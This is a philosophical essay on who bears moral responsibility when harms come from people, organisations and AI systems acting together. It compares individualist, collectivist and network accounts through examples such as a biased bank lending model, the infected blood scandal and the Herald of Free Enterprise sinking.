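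The infected blood scandal in Britain shows how hard it can be to hold particular members of a group responsible. The National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known and significant risk of infection, and the final report of a public inquiry, published in May 2024, found that the state had covered this up. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox lists mistakes by medical professionals, managers, politicians and others, who made poor decisions about licensing and buying the products, assessed the risks badly, misled people and failed to investigate.

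Storrs-Fox thinks that many of these people should answer for what they did, but that the responsibility of many of them may be fairly small, because some contributed little, some worked under pressure, and some understood only part of what was happening. According to the inquiry's report, this "does not diminish the appalling nature of what occurred." Even if a critic judged every person involved correctly, the individual faults might seem too small for what happened to the patients.

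### A higher duty of care

Miller argues that critics find too little individual blame in such cases because they apply the wrong standard. How much care a person owes depends on how much harm she could do and how much she could prevent. Someone with a deadly infectious disease has to take precautions that would be absurd for anyone else. A dermatologist who notices a dangerous lesion on a stranger in the subway may have a duty to tell him, while a passenger without medical training may not.

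A decision made in a group can do more harm than one made alone, because it can take effect in thousands of places. Suppose a car part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously. A driver who buys one can reasonably ignore the risk, but a manufacturer that buys a million has about a 63% chance that at least one will fail, if failures are independent. Large groups also split decisions among people who each know only some of the facts. A member may therefore have to ask more questions than she would alone, and to press her colleagues to think about who might get hurt.

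Members with enough knowledge and authority to shape the group's rules have what Miller calls caretaker responsibility. They must take reasonable steps to make the group behave well, as parents must with a young child. In the ignition switch case, Miller blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering despite his colleagues' doubts. She also blames those who set up a safety process with three reviewers, a majority vote and no room for a dissenting report. A mailroom worker who knew nothing about the switch has done nothing wrong.

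In the blood scandal, an official choosing products for a national health service was deciding for thousands of patients, so a risk of infection called for far more care than it would in a private purchase. One official's seemingly ordinary lapse may have been a serious failure by that standard. The risk was also known, which makes it harder for those in charge to say they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

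But a higher duty can't remove every excuse. A doctor who had good reason to trust the licensing authorities, and who checked what she could, might have met even the higher standard and still infected her patients. Critics also risk judging with hindsight, because after almost any disaster they can think of a rule that would have prevented it and then blame whoever failed to write it. Miller sensibly suggests that if a plane crashes because of a preventable combination of faults that nobody had ever expected, the failure may be excusable, but if another plane crashes for the same reason, somebody has probably been careless.

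Miller claims only that individuals bear the responsibility in *most* cases of this kind, and one of her examples shows why she needs the qualification. A dozen pilots are under orders to release all their bombs over a town containing a military stronghold. Because of a typing error, each plane carries three times the intended load, and the officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill. Fog hides the damage, and the enemy has jammed the radios. Thousands of civilians die. Miller thinks that the pilots may be blameless. She could still blame whoever designed a system in which one officer's illness left an order unchecked. That might be fair, but the fault is small compared with the destruction of a town.

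### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz wrote that he thought moral philosophers pay too much attention to the difference each person makes. Thousands of airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned much the same if any one of them had stayed at home. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz held that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's action is accountable for that action, however little her own part changes the result.

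Kutz's theory therefore depends on what it means to act together. Gilbert notes in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* that he has his own account of this. It centres on the intention to do one's part in something that several people are doing. Kutz's view remains individualist in an important respect, because a person becomes accountable through her own choice to take part. But it is hard to reconcile with Lewis's principle that no one can answer for another person's conduct, since an airman whose bombs fell in a field would still be accountable for the burning city.

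The theory of complicity works best when people understand what they are joining. Anyone who knowingly helped to conceal what had happened to the infected patients took part in a cover-up, and it would be a poor defence to say that it would have succeeded without their help. The theory helps much less with a nurse who gave a contaminated product believing it was safe. She intended to take part in treating a patient, and she did. If that made her complicit in the scandal, then Heroic would be complicit in the deaths of the six drivers, since she too kept working for the company. Miller rejects the suggestion that Heroic was wrong to work there at all. Keeping a pet tiger may be reprehensible because it endangers other people for no good purpose, but making cars and running a hospital are useful.

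A defender of Kutz could say that the nurse is accountable in a weaker sense, perhaps one that gives her reason to apologise or help the victims without making her guilty. This seems right, but accountability in that sense does not explain who bears the missing blame.

### Small faults and grave harms

Individualism is most convincing when a critic can point to a particular person's negligence. If one manager at the bank had received a report on the rejection rates and left it unread for a year, it would be odd to blame the team's culture instead. Naming him would also spare colleagues who had no way of knowing about the rates, and it would show the bank which practice to change.

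The position is harder to defend when many people make small, excusable mistakes that together do terrible harm. An individualist may answer that the size of a harm is a poor measure of guilt. Sverdlik discusses people who drive home drunk, only a few of whom are unlucky enough to hit a pedestrian. Those few are responsible for a death and the others for driving drunk, though all committed the same fault. Lewis similarly warned against treating poverty, unemployment and war as a measure of human wickedness, because individuals often have little power to prevent them.

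This answer works well for freak accidents. It is less satisfying when an organisation's way of working causes harm for years, because the harm then looks less like bad luck and more like a trait of the organisation. Storrs-Fox thinks that only the British state, as a group, was fully culpable for the catastrophe in the blood scandal. The Prime Minister of the day apologised on its behalf, although other people had made most of the decisions decades earlier. On Lewis's view, a prime minister can never become morally responsible for a colleague's act merely by agreeing to take the blame. His willingness to take it may be admirable, but the people who did wrong remain guilty.

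The lending team could produce the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the officer was careful, the vendor's engineers ran every test they knew of, and the managers took good advice when they designed the workflow. An individualist can still say that the bank should compensate the applicants and reopen their files, since a duty to put things right doesn't require guilt. But he would have to tell the applicants that nobody was to blame for the years of discrimination they suffered.

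## The case for holding the group itself responsible

Collectivists about responsibility think that some organised groups can deserve blame in their own right, whether or not any of their members do. So a collectivist can tell the rejected applicants that the bank itself was to blame.

The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates the view with the sinking of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which List (2019) also discusses in *Group Responsibility*. The ferry sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found that the ferry's operator had very bad safety standards, and one commentator wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Yet the law held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm.

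List, who is a collectivist himself, rejects the argument that the company must be guilty because somebody has to be. He imagines a freak crush of pedestrians in a town centre. People are hurt, but neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the council did anything wrong. Nobody is to blame, and it would be silly to blame the crowd. A collectivist therefore has to explain how a ferry company differs from a crowd.

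### How a company can act on its own reasons

Peter French's influential paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) argues that a company can itself be morally responsible. A crowd is just the people in it, but a company can replace its whole staff and remain the same company. French also pointed out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that some descriptions fit only groups. For example, no individual can disband or pass an amendment. This alone doesn't show that groups can be responsible, because only a crowd can disperse, and that doesn't make crowds guilty of anything.

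French's main argument is that companies can act intentionally, which he accepted an agent must do to be accountable in the sense that matters for blame. He thought they could do so through what he called a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of a chart showing who answers to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising a decision as the company's own.

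A bank's head of lending might approve a new rule for scoring applicants in order to impress her boss. But if the bank's organization chart gives her authority over such rules, she followed the proper procedure, and the rule serves the bank's policy of making small loans more profitable, then her approval is also the bank's act, done for profit. French borrowed from the philosopher Donald Davidson the idea that one event can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. If she had slipped in a rule to help her brother get a loan, she would have acted intentionally, but the bank would not have.

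Critics replied that companies often don't make decisions the way their organization charts show. French's defenders could count informal habits as part of the structure, but that makes it harder to tell what the company intended. A bank might forbid discrimination in its handbook while paying bonuses that discourage employees from checking for it. I suspect most employees could tell which of these is the bank's policy, but an outsider with only the handbook would get it wrong.

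### Fit to be held responsible

Intentional action isn't enough for blame. A fox can raid a henhouse intentionally. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions that any agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
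3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) shows how Volkswagen meets all three conditions for responsibility. Cheating on emissions tests harmed other people. The company could understand that harm and knew the law. It was free to comply, since nobody forced it to cheat.

List explains that, to judge its options, an organisation needs procedures that allow moral questions onto its agenda and let the answers guide what it does. A bank's board could ask whether a scoring rule is fair to applicants, vote on it, and require the lending department to act on the result. To have control, the organisation must have had a safer course open to it, and its choice must have come from its own way of deciding. A bank does not meet this second condition if a clerk hits the wrong key and sends out a thousand rejection letters,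 because the bank did not choose to reject those people.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought talk of a group's attitudes was plainly metaphorical. To say that the working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, he wrote, is only to say that all or most workers are. List thinks this may be right about a social class, but not about a firm. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if a science can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have some reason to believe it really is one.

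A sceptic can reply that the profit-maximising firm is a convenient simplification. But even if List is right, his argument establishes rather little, because his standard for agency is so low that a thermostat meets it: it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to close the gap. Whether a group can be held responsible therefore depends mostly on the second of the three conditions, the capacity to judge right and wrong.

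### A test for treating several agents as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test, based only on behaviour, for whether a group behaves like a single agent. Something counts as an agent with a given goal if it responds rationally in pursuit of that goal, whatever its circumstances. In the main version of the test, this means it always picks an option that serves the goal at least as well as any other.

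To test a group, one starts with a detailed causal model that includes every member. One then builds a simpler model in which a single agent stands in for several of them. One translation, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and another, ω, does the same for interventions, such as a tax that changes what members want. Roughly, the simple model is valid if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

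P(τ(detailed outcome), given *y*) = P(simple outcome, given ω(*y*)).

So the simple model has to predict what the group does both when left alone and when someone interferes with it. If the model also behaves as a rational agent, it makes sense to treat the members as a single agent. An interesting agent must also change its behaviour when circumstances change, because anything at all can count as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally.

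The idea comes from work on AI safety. In one common design for learning systems, for example, an "actor" picks actions that a "critic" predicts will earn a high reward, while the critic tries only to predict accurately. Neither part aims at the real reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the pair is equivalent to a single agent that does aim at it.

The researchers also simulated five countries with a thousand citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences to see whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

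| How each country decides | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The citizens were equally rational in all three cases, but countries that let a random citizen decide were not usefully predictable as single agents. This fits French's and List's emphasis on a group's structure. The researchers offer the simulation as a proof of concept with simplified assumptions, and don't claim that their definition captures everything philosophers mean by agency. It certainly doesn't capture responsibility, since a shoal of fish avoiding a predator might meet it. Showing that a bank meets it would therefore be only the first, easy part of what a collectivist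 needs to show.

### The discursive dilemma

Many collectivists use a voting puzzle to show that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views. For example, a three-person loan committee might have a rule to lend if, and only if, the applicant's income and credit record are both good enough.

| | Is the income good enough? | Is the credit record good enough? | Should we lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
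| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The committee refuses the loan by two to one if it votes on the loan directly, but lends if it votes on income and credit record separately and then applies its rule. The results differ because the majorities on income and credit record are different pairs. A and B think the income is good enough, while A and C think the credit record is. Only A thinks both are good enough, so only A votes for the loan in the direct vote.

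Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls the general version the discursive dilemma and argues that any group with declared purposes will run into it.

The committee has to explain its decision to the applicant. If it just voted on the loan, it would have to tell her that her income and credit record were fine, that it required nothing else, and that it was turning her down. It could avoid this by never taking a collective view on income or credit records, but then it would have no reasons to give her. Pettit thinks groups like this have to reason as a group, even when this means overriding what most members think about a particular question.

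Changing the voting system cannot fully solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent views the members might have, gives every member equal weight, and settles every question by the same method. A group can avoid this result by relaxing one of these conditions. The committee that votes on income and credit record relaxes the third, because it treats those questions differently from the question of the loan.

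Suppose the committee adds a third condition, good collateral, and each member thinks the applicant fails exactly one condition, a different one for each member. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank lends even though all three members think it shouldn't. If the borrower then falls behind and loses her home, A, B and C can each truthfully say that they thought the loan was a mistake.

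This shows that a group's decision can't always be inferred from what most of its members think about that decision, but it doesn't show that the group is to blame. A spreadsheet could also count the votes on each condition and apply the rule, and nobody would blame it for the result.

Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, adds that those who argue from such cases give too little attention to how well each member assessed the reasons. This is a serious problem for the collectivist. If the loan broke the bank's rule, the applicant failed at least one condition that two of the three members voted she met. If those two were careless, they are to blame. If the evidence misled them, it also misled the committee, which had no other evidence. Either way, there is no obvious blame left over for the group. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility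 Morally Deficient?*, similarly argues that individualists can handle these cases without leaving any responsibility unassigned.

The members also have more power than the table shows. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that members can control their group's attitudes by voting strategically. In the original case, B could stop the loan by voting that the income is too low, even though he thinks it is high enough. C could do the same with the credit record. Although it would be odd to blame B for failing to lie, we could fairly blame him if he saw that the group was about to approve a loan most of them opposed and didn't warn his colleagues.

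A better argument for collectivism than the dilemma is that members may have excuses that the group lacks, as Pettit (2007) claims in *Responsibility Incorporated*. For example, one loan officer at a bank may know that a local factory is about to close, while another knows that a loan applicant works there. If neither has any reason to talk to the other, neither can be expected to see that the applicant is about to lose her income. But the bank has both facts in its files, and it seems fair to say that it should have put them together.

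An individualist will look for the manager who should have linked the files, and often there is one. When there isn't, because the managers designed the system carefully and took good advice, the individualist will say that the bank's ignorance was reasonable too. So the disagreement is about whether we may expect more of a bank than of everyone who works there. I think we sometimes may, because a bank can pool what hundreds of people know and spend years improving its methods, while each manager has a limited budget and perhaps two years in the job. But this has to be defended case by case and can't be shown with a table of votes.

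### Can a group feel guilty?

Someone who blames a wrongdoer usually wants him to feel bad about what he did. Christopher Kutz and Matthew Baddorf object that groups have no feelings or consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baddorf argues that only conscious things have minds, so groups, which are not conscious, are the wrong kind of thing to hold responsible.

List agrees that groups aren't conscious. Consciousness seems to need massive, rapid feedback of the kind found in the human cortex, and an organisation has nothing like it. But he thinks the lack of consciousness affects a group's rights, not its responsibility. A bank has no experiences, so we don't owe it kindness for its own sake, but it can still be held responsible because it can judge its options and choose badly.

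Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have something that functions like guilt. People who feel guilty believe that they have culpably broken a norm, and this moves them to apologise and make amends. A bank's board could accept a finding that the bank had discriminated, apologise to the applicants, compensate them and rewrite the scoring rule. On this view one can even tell remorse from public relations, since an apology is worth little if the bank keeps the rule.

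Christopher Thompson (not the Thompson who described the problem of many hands) replies that this is only going through the motions. We want wrongdoers to care about the people they hurt. In his view, a group can't do this because its attitudes can only be about propositions, such as "the bank treated these applicants unfairly", and never about the applicants themselves. Piovarchy mentions the possible answer that caring might consist in valuing something and acting accordingly. On that account, a firm that buys safety equipment for its workers at the expense of its long-term profits would care about them. Thompson would presumably say that the firm is still only going through the motions, and I can't see how either side could settle the matter by pointing to what companies do.

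Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, concedes more to the critics. She thinks functional states aren't enough, since present-day machines could have them without being blameworthy. An important purpose of blame is to make its target feel remorse, so she adds a fourth condition to List and Pettit's three: a blameworthy agent must be capable of "moral self-awareness", a felt recognition that it has done wrong.

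Unlike Baddorf, Collins thinks that groups can meet this condition through their members. A group is morally self-aware when a member feels "I did wrong", where the "I" is the group. The member must feel this within the remit of her role, because of that role, while performing it, and from the group's point of view. The bank's chief executive might feel this when she reads the audit, even if she joined the bank after the discrimination ended. Collins gives a similar example about humiliation. A lecturer who doesn't personally care about university rankings may still feel humiliated, as a member of staff, when her university falls in them. The feeling occurs in her, but the concern about rankings comes from the university, so Collins attributes the whole emotion to the university. She doesn't think that a lecturer's hunger transfers to the university in this way, because being hungry isn't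 part of the job.

A sceptic can accept this description and still say that only the lecturer feels anything. Collins agrees that there is just one feeling and that it occurs in one place. She compares it to a spokesperson's statement, which only one person makes but which also belongs to the organisation. The comparison works for statements, but I find it less persuasive for suffering, because what makes suffering matter is how it feels to whoever has it.

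Her view also raises a problem of fairness. If a company can feel remorse only through its employees, then blame that produces remorse has to hurt at least one of them. That employee might even be the engineer who spent months warning everyone about the ignition switch. Collins distinguishes what people feel as part of the organisation from what they feel as private individuals, but she allows that one may cause the other.

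The functional account may be enough for the applicants. They could reasonably want the bank to admit what it did, pay them back and stop, and a bank can do all of that without feeling anything. Anyone who thinks blame is pointless unless it hurts the one blamed will have to either accept Collins's account or give up on blaming groups.

### Companies built to ignore moral reasons

List and Pettit's conditions also seem to give companies an easy way to avoid responsibility. Piovarchy imagines a firm, ACME, whose founders wrote a constitution that forbids it to consider the environment or give up any profit to protect it. ACME destroys part of the Amazon rainforest and poisons the groundwater. It couldn't have weighed villagers' interest in a clean forest, so by the second and third conditions it isn't responsible. Yet this inability seems more like a reason to blame ACME than to excuse it.

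Piovarchy thinks the villagers are angry about what ACME is doing to them now, and that blaming the founders, or blaming the company for having lost the capacity earlier, would miss this. He proposes that an agent is blameworthy when its action expresses an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason. On this view, ACME is blameworthy even if its constitution leaves it no alternative, because it understands that its waste will make people ill and treats this as no reason to stop.

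This would make it harder for a company to escape blame by design. But on Piovarchy's account, ACME is in the same position as a psychopath who can't understand moral reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether such psychopaths are blameworthy. Anyone who excuses them will probably want to excuse ACME too, and blame its founders instead.

To deal with the problem before any harm occurs, List suggests that the law could refuse a licence to powerful organisations in high-stakes businesses unless they show that they have procedures for making moral judgments and acting on them. Under this proposal, if the ferry company really was unfit to be held responsible, it should never have been allowed to run ferries. The proposal is attractive even if one rejects the rest of his theory. But a company could satisfy the regulator with an ethics committee that everyone ignores, so somebody would have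 to check that the committee's decisions affected what the company did.

### What a group's guilt means for its members

According to List, the bank's guilt would imply very little about the people who work there. When a person throws a punch, her muscles and brain contribute, but the punch is her action, not theirs. In the same way, what a group agent does is the group's action, even though it can't act without its members. Relatedly, Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people is nothing more than those people, so if it is responsible, each of them seems to be. But an organised group, she said, also has a method of making decisions, so one can't simply divide its responsibility among its members.

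Collectivists also use this point to answer the charge that blaming groups harms the innocent. They argue that a bank can be guilty even if its cleaners are not.

If a court fines the bank heavily, the cleaners might still lose their jobs, even though nobody blames them. This is an objection to certain punishments, not to holding the bank responsible. Sending a burglar to prison can also impoverish his innocent children, but we don't conclude that he was innocent too. List mentions restrictions on what a company may do as an alternative to fines. For example, a court could ban the bank from automated lending for a few years, although some people might lose their jobs even then.

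The opposite worry is that blaming the bank lets guilty individuals escape blame. List thinks members can be responsible for the parts they knowingly and voluntarily played. Managers may have carried out the bank's decisions, directors and shareholders may have authorised them, and founders or policy makers may have designed the organisation badly. He also includes regulators among those who authorise what a group does. Blaming the bank doesn't reduce the blame any of them deserve, since there is no fixed amount of blame to divide.

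This argument seems logically right, but it won't reassure everyone. A prosecutor with a small budget may accept a fine from a bank and never look for the director who ignored the audit. That director will welcome the conclusion that the problem was institutional. Anyone who blames a company should therefore keep asking what its directors did, and should be suspicious when the directors are the first to say that the company is at fault.

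A group's guilt can also create duties for its members. If the bank owes the applicants an apology and a fresh decision, someone has to write the letters and reopen the files, because the bank can act only through people. Much of this may fall to the manager who joined last week, and if she puts the files away without reviewing them, she will have done something wrong herself.

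## The case for responsibility spread over a network

A vendor built the bank's lending model, perhaps using records of loans that other lenders had made years earlier. No board governs the bank, the vendor and those lenders together, and most of the people involved have never met. So even someone who thinks companies can be guilty may not find one company to blame for the whole outcome. Some philosophers conclude that an outcome can be attributed to a network of people and artefacts that is neither an individual nor a group agent.

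### Harmless acts that add up to harm

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*. It concerns good or bad outcomes of acts that are each morally neutral, or too slight for anyone to normally judge. Suppose an engineer trains the model on past loans, a manager asks for forty files a morning, and an officer follows the recommendation on her screen. Most people wouldn't call any of these acts wrong, but together they deny loans to qualified applicants.

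Floridi thinks moral philosophers overlook such cases because they look for intentions. If Alice and Bob intend different acts that together cause harm, it doesn't follow that they intended the harm. His explanation is a little unfair to individualists like Sverdlik, who also blame people for negligence. But the same problem arises when nobody was negligent either.

He says a moral evaluation can start with the agent, the action or whoever the action affects, and his alternative is to start with the last. The applicants are worse off whatever the officer's motives were, so one can ask which agents brought this about and how to make them do better.

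For this he borrows an idea from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Inputs pass forward through the units to produce an output. When the output is wrong, a procedure called back propagation works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections. Floridi proposes treating a society, or a small part of one, in a similar way:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
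2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome, for example by changing rules or incentives.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent can overturn the default by showing that it wasn't involved. To count as an agent, something must regulate its own actions to some extent, interact with others and learn from those interactions. Floridi thinks most people and some artificial systems qualify.

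At the bank, the engineer, the manager, the officer and the compliance staff would all start out fully responsible. The model might too, if it kept learning from the officers' decisions, but a model the vendor froze before selling it would probably be only a tool. An officer who was on leave throughout could clear herself. The bank and the vendor would then change the model or the targets, compare rejection rates a month later, and repeat this until the unfair rejections stopped.

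Floridi insists that the responsibility belongs to the agents and not to the network, which separates him from collectivists like List and Pettit. He is closer to Zimmerman, who held that everyone who helps push a boulder onto a vehicle is fully responsible. But unlike Zimmerman's would-be killers, Floridi's agents may have had no idea what they were doing.

### Borrowing from strict liability

Floridi expects his third step to surprise philosophers more than lawyers, because it resembles strict liability, which is legal responsibility for damage whether or not anyone intended it or was careless. The law most often applies strict liability to people who keep animals and companies that sell defective products. Floridi adopts the idea of responsibility without fault but makes it moral, with or without a legal penalty.

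He illustrates it with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the court held all three members of an illegal row fully responsible, including the pair who had been riding lawfully until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In 1931, when a fourth boat moored alongside three others on a river where three was the limit, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

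The boats don't quite fit Floridi's rule about excuses. The first three were involved, since there is no row of four without them, but they escaped responsibility because they had little control over the row. Floridi accepts this, and suggests that responsibility could sometimes vary with an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. The change makes his view fairer but brings it closer to individualism. Compliance staff who asked for the rejection figures and were refused would be like the moored boats, and an individualist would also excuse them because they had little control.

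Floridi's view remains distinctive in where it places the burden of proof. An individualist critic must show that the officer contributed, had control and should have known better. On Floridi's view, the critic need only show that the officer contributed, and the officer must then explain why she should be excused. This helps applicants who can't see inside the bank, but it also exposes to blame a junior employee who can't get the evidence that would clear her.

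Floridi admits that blaming people regardless of intention can seem unfair. He says it is unfair in some tragic cases, but that in others people have had fair warning. He wants everyone in a network to know that all of them will answer for the outcome, and to know that the others know it, so that they restrain one another. Cyclists can restrain one another because they can see who is riding beside them, but an engineer at the vendor can't see how fast the loan officer is working. Floridi also concedes that a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign in protest more easily than a young employee can.

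Back propagation in a real neural network doesn't treat every connection as equally at fault. It adjusts each one according to its effect on the error. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes something closer to this for the companies and people who build and deploy AI systems. Each party gets a weight between 0 and 1 for each harm, depending on how much it contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen. Institutions bear the rest:

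institutional share = 1 − (sum of the parties' weights).

If the vendor's weight were 0.4, the managers' 0.3 and the officer's 0.1, institutions would bear the remaining 0.2. This approach is gentler on people who contributed very little. But it assumes that responsibility adds up to a fixed total, which the boulder case gives us reason to doubt. It also blames institutions only because some responsibility is left over, which is a weak reason to blame anybody.

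### The officer and her software as one agent

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, questions whether the officer and the model are separate agents. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, he argues, the agent is the student, the database, and the software and hardware connecting them, all taken together, because no part could do it alone. He calls such combinations extended agencies and thinks moral responsibility belongs to each of them as a whole.

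Hanson thinks a machine can share responsibility with people, though he doesn't think it can be guilty by itself. In one of his examples, a man provokes his victim into chasing him into the street, where an accomplice runs the victim down with a car. Only the two killers knew what they were doing and could choose. But Hanson says responsibility also requires the deed itself, which couldn't have been done without the car. He concludes that the two men and the car are responsible together.

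Hanson had earlier treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008). Ronald Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object doesn't become morally responsible just because it was necessary to the outcome. Hanson's later version claims less about the object, but it still argues from what was necessary to the deed. This reasoning fails in his own example, because the victim's running into the street was also necessary to the murder. If everything necessary to a deed belongs to the agent responsible for it, the victim shares responsibility for his own murder. The rejected applicants would also share responsibility for their rejections, since they had to apply before they could be rejected. Hanson sets aside factors that are negligible,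 like the make of the car, or always present, like gravity, but the victim's part in the murder is neither negligible nor always present.

His argument is stronger where nobody can work out who did what. His main example is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients in several European countries for donated organs. He argues that if such a system learned from experience, we would eventually be unable to separate its contribution from that of the people using it. We already judge a person as a whole, without working out how much of her conduct came from her genes, her upbringing or a passing impulse. We might have to judge an officer and her software together in the same way.

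This also suggests a different remedy. Hanson points out that when a court takes away a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up a dangerous combination of person and car. A bank could similarly keep both the officer and the model but have her decide borderline cases before she sees its recommendation. Some combinations are worth keeping, though. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue that AI tools can either enhance users' moral agency or undermine their autonomy and reduce their responsibility. An officer might notice the discrimination herself if her screen showed rejection rates for each group, but she might stop reading the files if it displayed only a large green button.

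### Responsibility to someone

Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, argue that neither individual nor collective accounts of responsibility can handle some mixtures of people and AI. They mean complex systems, whose behaviour arises from interactions and feedback among the parts, so studying each part alone can't fully explain it. A small change in one place may have large effects elsewhere.

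A complex system may contain nobody who meets the usual conditions for individual blame. According to Lyreskog and colleagues, most accounts of collective responsibility require that members know they belong to the group, identify with it, intend the outcome as a group, and all contribute to it. The vendor's engineer may never have heard of the loan officer, and neither intended to discriminate.

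This is a good argument against relying on joint commitments, but it doesn't refute List and Pettit. On their view, a bank can be responsible because of how it makes decisions, even if its cleaners don't identify with it. The argument for a separate network view is therefore strongest when several organisations produce the outcome together, and weaker when one of them could have controlled it.

Lyreskog and colleagues propose to treat responsibility as a relation between parties. The bank has backward-looking responsibility to an applicant for her rejection if it would be fitting for her to hold the bank responsible for it. The bank has forward-looking responsibility to her for a fair decision if it owes it to her to bring one about. The proposal draws on bioethics, where writers use related ideas to discuss families who care for relatives with dementia and patients who make difficult decisions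 with others.

They expect forward-looking responsibility to dominate for two reasons. The aim of a relational approach is to build good relationships, and blame is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. People also usually analyse systems in order to improve them. The second reason is more about analysts than about what anyone owes the applicants. An applicant may care a great deal about what the system did to her and very little about improving it. The definition leaves room for her complaint, since it depends on what it would be fitting for *her* to do. But we still need the older theories to explain when blame is fitting, because the definition doesn't.

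### Giving each part a task

Someone also has to decide who does what. In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025) treat responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They call this approach functionalist because it focuses on what responsibility does, and they apply it to AI systems as well as people.

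Their main example is a design by Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello with two safeguards. Engineers first train a system under ethical constraints, so that a trading program, for instance, seeks profit only within limits on where its money comes from and goes. A second program then checks each decision against explicit rules before the system acts on it. People can inspect the second program's reasoning even if they can't follow the trained system's.

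Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues leave ultimate responsibility with people and say that guilt and punishment are irrelevant to machines. Mälardalen University's summary of the research, *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, adds that an AI system is responsible for performing its tasks, but not morally or legally. So their proposal doesn't need a machine that could deserve blame. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026), a preprint that builds on the proposal, separates the responsibilities of designers, operators and institutions from the tasks of AI systems.

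*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses teams of people and robot swarms, recommends writing such divisions down and matching each responsibility to the ability and authority of whoever has it. It also pairs roles with evidence, such as mission logs for a human operator. The lending team's version might look like this:

| Part of the network | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | Test the model's recommendations across groups before each release | Test reports |
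| Lending model | Score applications within the limits set in training | Log of scores |
| Checking program | Stop recommendations that break the bank's rules | Log of blocked cases |
| Loan officer | Question doubtful recommendations and override them if necessary | Written reasons |
| Compliance unit | Compare rejection rates every month | Monthly figures |

The checking program could easily miss the original problem, because it might pass every rejection if it checked applications one at a time. The design would therefore also need a program or person to check the totals, and someone with the authority to act on them.

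### Is this only liability under another name?

Critics can object that responsibility without fault isn't moral responsibility. A company can owe compensation for a defective kettle even if it took all reasonable care, and we don't usually think worse of it. If "faultless responsibility" means only that the officer, the engineer and the manager must help put things right, we already have terms for that, such as liability and forward-looking responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate these notions.

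Floridi is not entirely consistent about blame. He says that agents who cause a bad outcome are morally answerable for it, meaning that they are open to blame. But when he answers the charge of unfairness, he says that holding them responsible is meant to prevent harm, not to blame or punish them. The charge still stands if he means blame, and if he means only prevention, he is no longer discussing guilt.

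People may bear some responsibility for an outcome without being at fault. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse about the death than a bystander did. Similarly, the loan officer might owe the applicants an explanation, and feel that she owes them an apology, without having done wrong. Floridi appeals to a related idea, Tony Honoré's "outcome responsibility", which people bear for what they cause, even through bad luck. These ideas don't show that the officer is *fully* responsible for years of discrimination, and it is hard to see how they could apply to software that feels nothing about the outcome.

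### What everyone bears, and who answers for it

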